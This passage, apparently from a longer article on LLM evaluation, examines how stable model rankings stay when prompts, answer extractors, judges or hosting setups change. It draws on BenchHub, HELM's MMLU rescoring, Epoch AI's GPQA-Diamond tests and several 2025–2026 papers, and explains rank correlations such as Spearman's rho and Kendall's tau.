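Some models strongly prefer one letter or position. Llama2-7B ranked last on the ordinary test with 41.8%, but came first with 66.4% when the correct option was always A. The ordinary test spreads correct answers fairly evenly across the letters, with between 3,222 and 3,776 on each, which averages out much of the effect of this preference.

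### A 98% extraction failure that hardly changed the ranking

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) presents BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks with every question labelled by subject and skill. The researchers tested 15 open models on it in English and Korean and asked for most answers in `\boxed{}`. In Korean, the extractor failed on 97.99% of the answers from Google's Gemma-3-4B, compared with 13.33% in English. The researchers counted these answers as wrong, partly because following an instruction in Korean is itself a skill.

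The researchers then improved the Korean extraction rules and rescored every response. Gemma-3-4B's failure rate fell to 1.14%, Olmo-3-7B's fell from 66.77% to 14.81%, and no model's rate remained above 15%. Yet the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.99. They read 160 of the responses that still failed and found a valid answer in only two.

This figure is Spearman's rank correlation, which has the same range as tau but uses the number of places d that each of the n models moved:

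`rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))`

If the last of 15 models climbs two places, the two models it passes each drop one place and the other 12 stay where they were. The sum of d² is then 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, and rho is 1 − 36/3,360, or 0.99. Rho is this high mostly because it covers the whole ranking, including the 12 models that didn't move. With only five models, the same climb would give 0.70.

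Rho also does not measure how many points a model gained to move up the ranking. In one of the paper's tables of Korean results, the three lowest scores are 19.0% for Gemma-3-4B, 26.5% for Olmo-3-7B and 45.5% for Ministral-8B. If the other scores stayed the same, Gemma would have to gain more than 26.5 points to climb two places, while a gain of 7 points would leave its rank unchanged and rho at exactly 1. Someone choosing a small model for Korean could therefore badly misjudge it from its old score, even though the ranking as a whole was nearly right.

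Gemma's actual gain is unknown because the paper does not report the rescored accuracies. Its tables also conflict. One lists Gemma's remaining failures as 1.14% and another as 43.40%. A score of 19% also seems too high for a model with 98% of its answers counted as wrong.

The order held because the extractor's worst failures affected two models at the bottom of a table whose scores range from 19% to 71%. In the 2025 rescoring of MATH-Hard, by contrast, the failures affected whole model families, and the top 20 changed almost completely. In BenchHub, the choice of questions changed the ranking much more than the extractor did. In English, 29.5% of model pairs changed order between science questions and questions on art and sports, a tau of about 0.4.

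### Developers' MMLU scores against HELM's

Mai and Liang compared their HELM scores on MMLU for 25 models with the scores the developers had published. HELM used the same five examples per subject for every model. Half of the scores differed by 1.2 points or less, and seven differed by more than 2 points. Claude 3 Opus stayed first, and only 15 of the 300 pairs of models changed order, which gives a Kendall's tau of about 0.90.

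| Model | Published | HELM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 78.5 | 73.5 | −5.0 |
| Claude Instant | 73.4 | 68.8 | −4.6 |
| GPT-4 | 86.4 | 82.4 | −4.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 56.6 | −3.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 79.0 | 75.9 | −3.1 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 77.6 | 77.8 | +0.2 |
| Phi-2 | 56.7 | 58.4 | +1.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 64.3 | 66.1 | +1.8 |

Although tau is high, commercial and open models' scores mostly moved in opposite directions. All eight commercial models scored lower in HELM, by 3.1 points on average, while 13 of the 17 open models scored higher. In 12 of the 15 reversals, an open model overtook a commercial one. For example, Mixtral 8x22B trailed Claude 3 Sonnet by 1.4 points in the published scores and led it by 1.9 in HELM. Only one of the 136 pairs of open models changed order, so the published scores are a good guide to how open models rank against each other, but a weaker guide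 to whether a commercial model beats an open one of similar strength.

Mai and Liang mention several differences that could have lowered the commercial models' scores. OpenAI had tested a private version of GPT-4. Mai and Liang had to reformat HELM's standard prompt for Claude 2.1 because Anthropic's interface rejected it. Claude 3 answered in full sentences until they added an instruction to reply with a single letter. Claude 2.1's published score of 78.5 also appears in Google's Gemini table as the score for Claude 2 with chain of thought, which HELM did not use.

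Mistral 7B and Phi-2 were the only open models to change order. Mistral led by 3.4 points in the published scores but trailed by 1.8 in HELM. With about 14,000 questions, this is unlikely to be due to chance. Mistral also led by 5.6 points in Alzahrani and colleagues' five-shot runs, which compared the probabilities of the answer letters. The reversal may therefore come from HELM's prompt, or from making the model write the letter, rather than from an inflated published score for Mistral.

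### Prompts and temperatures on GPQA-Diamond

Epoch AI tested different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's gpt-oss at high reasoning effort on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference of about 12 questions. The standard error of one run is about 3 points, and Epoch AI saw similar variation when it repeated a single setup.

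The test can't rule out a real effect of a few points. If we treat two runs as independent, detecting a 3-point difference would take about 1,500 questions per setting. The test also provides no direct evidence about rankings, because it covers only one model. But it suggests that changing the wording of the prompt no longer moves a reasoning model's score on such a test by tens of points, as it did for some older models. Epoch AI reports that developers' GPQA-Diamond scores match those from independent runs.

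Other choices had larger effects. On SWE-bench Verified, where models repair real software, changing the scaffold (the program that runs the model as an agent and gives it tools) moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Epoch AI found that the choice of company hosting an open model often had the largest effect. Some hosts returned empty or truncated responses, and one ignored the requested level of reasoning effort. Such faults can lower one model's score without affecting other models' scores.

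### How comparable the four results are

| Evidence | Models | Best minus worst score | Questions | How evenly the change affected models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU with different examples | 11 | 32 points | 14,042 | effects differed by at most 6 points |
| BenchHub's new extractor | 15 | 52 points | about 21,500 | mainly two models near the bottom |
| HELM against published MMLU scores | 25 | 55 points | about 14,000 | commercial models lost, most open ones gained |
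| gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond | 1 | – | 198 | not tested |

The first result is the best evidence that a setting can be harmless, because only the examples changed and they affected the models similarly. Much of the stability in the second and third results comes from the wide range of scores, which left most pairs of models too far apart for any reasonable change to reverse their order. A ranking of five models with close scores would change more easily.

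### When to expect a stable order

A ranking can change even when scores move little compared with the distance between the best and worst models. In *MÖVE*, the German public-sector benchmark, changing the prompt typically moved a model's overall score by only 14% of that distance. But tau between prompts was only 0.68, and some models shifted by as many as seven places, because many had nearly equal scores. Stability depends more on how large the gaps between neighbouring models are compared with the differences in how the change affects them.

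Two models can also score so close together that their order means nothing. When Alzahrani and colleagues removed the subject name from the zero-shot MMLU prompt, Yi-6B and Llama2-70B-chat swapped ranks, but they had been only 0.01 points apart, which is one or two questions out of 14,042.

Results that seem to conflict can be compatible, because a ranking counts as altered even if only two neighbouring models swap places. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that a single change to the prompt altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, but one such swap leaves tau at 0.87. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found an average tau of 0.89 for six models across 12 wordings of the judge's prompt. The safest and least safe models almost never changed places with others, and the reversals were among the four in between.

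Stability also requires a scorer that can read every model's answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave models the same questions in 12 prompt templates. The table shows the average rank correlation between templates under two ways of scoring:

| Benchmark | Models | Rule-based scoring | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
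| GPQA-Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On the first three tests, the rule-based method compared the probabilities of the options. Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across templates with this method, but stayed close to 90% with the judge. On MATH, the rule-based method extracted answers carefully and checked them for mathematical equality, and its ranking was as stable as the judge's. Much of the apparent effect of the prompt therefore came from the scoring method. The correlations are rough, however, because with only four models, one swap between neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation to 0.8.

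The judge can also make a ranking unstable. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the judge's instructions and found that the ranking of dialogue models on MT-Bench never changed. But on SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension test, tau was only 0.18, and GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third.

A larger test reduces only the instability that comes from chance. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for models that work on tables of data, includes a proof that disagreement between two independent benchmarks of equal size falls exponentially as they grow. The pair of models hardest to tell apart determines the rate.

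A stable ranking can still be wrong. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, reworded the questions of six benchmarks for 34 models. Scores fell, but the ranking stayed fairly stable. This is less surprising given that the models' average scores ranged from 24% to 87%. They took each model's most probable first token as its answer. Gemma-7B-Instruct scored 23% on MMLU this way, about the same as guessing, although *Look at the Text* had measured 50.8% from its written answers. If the scoring program misreads a model's answers in the same way under every wording, the model will keep the same undeserved rank.
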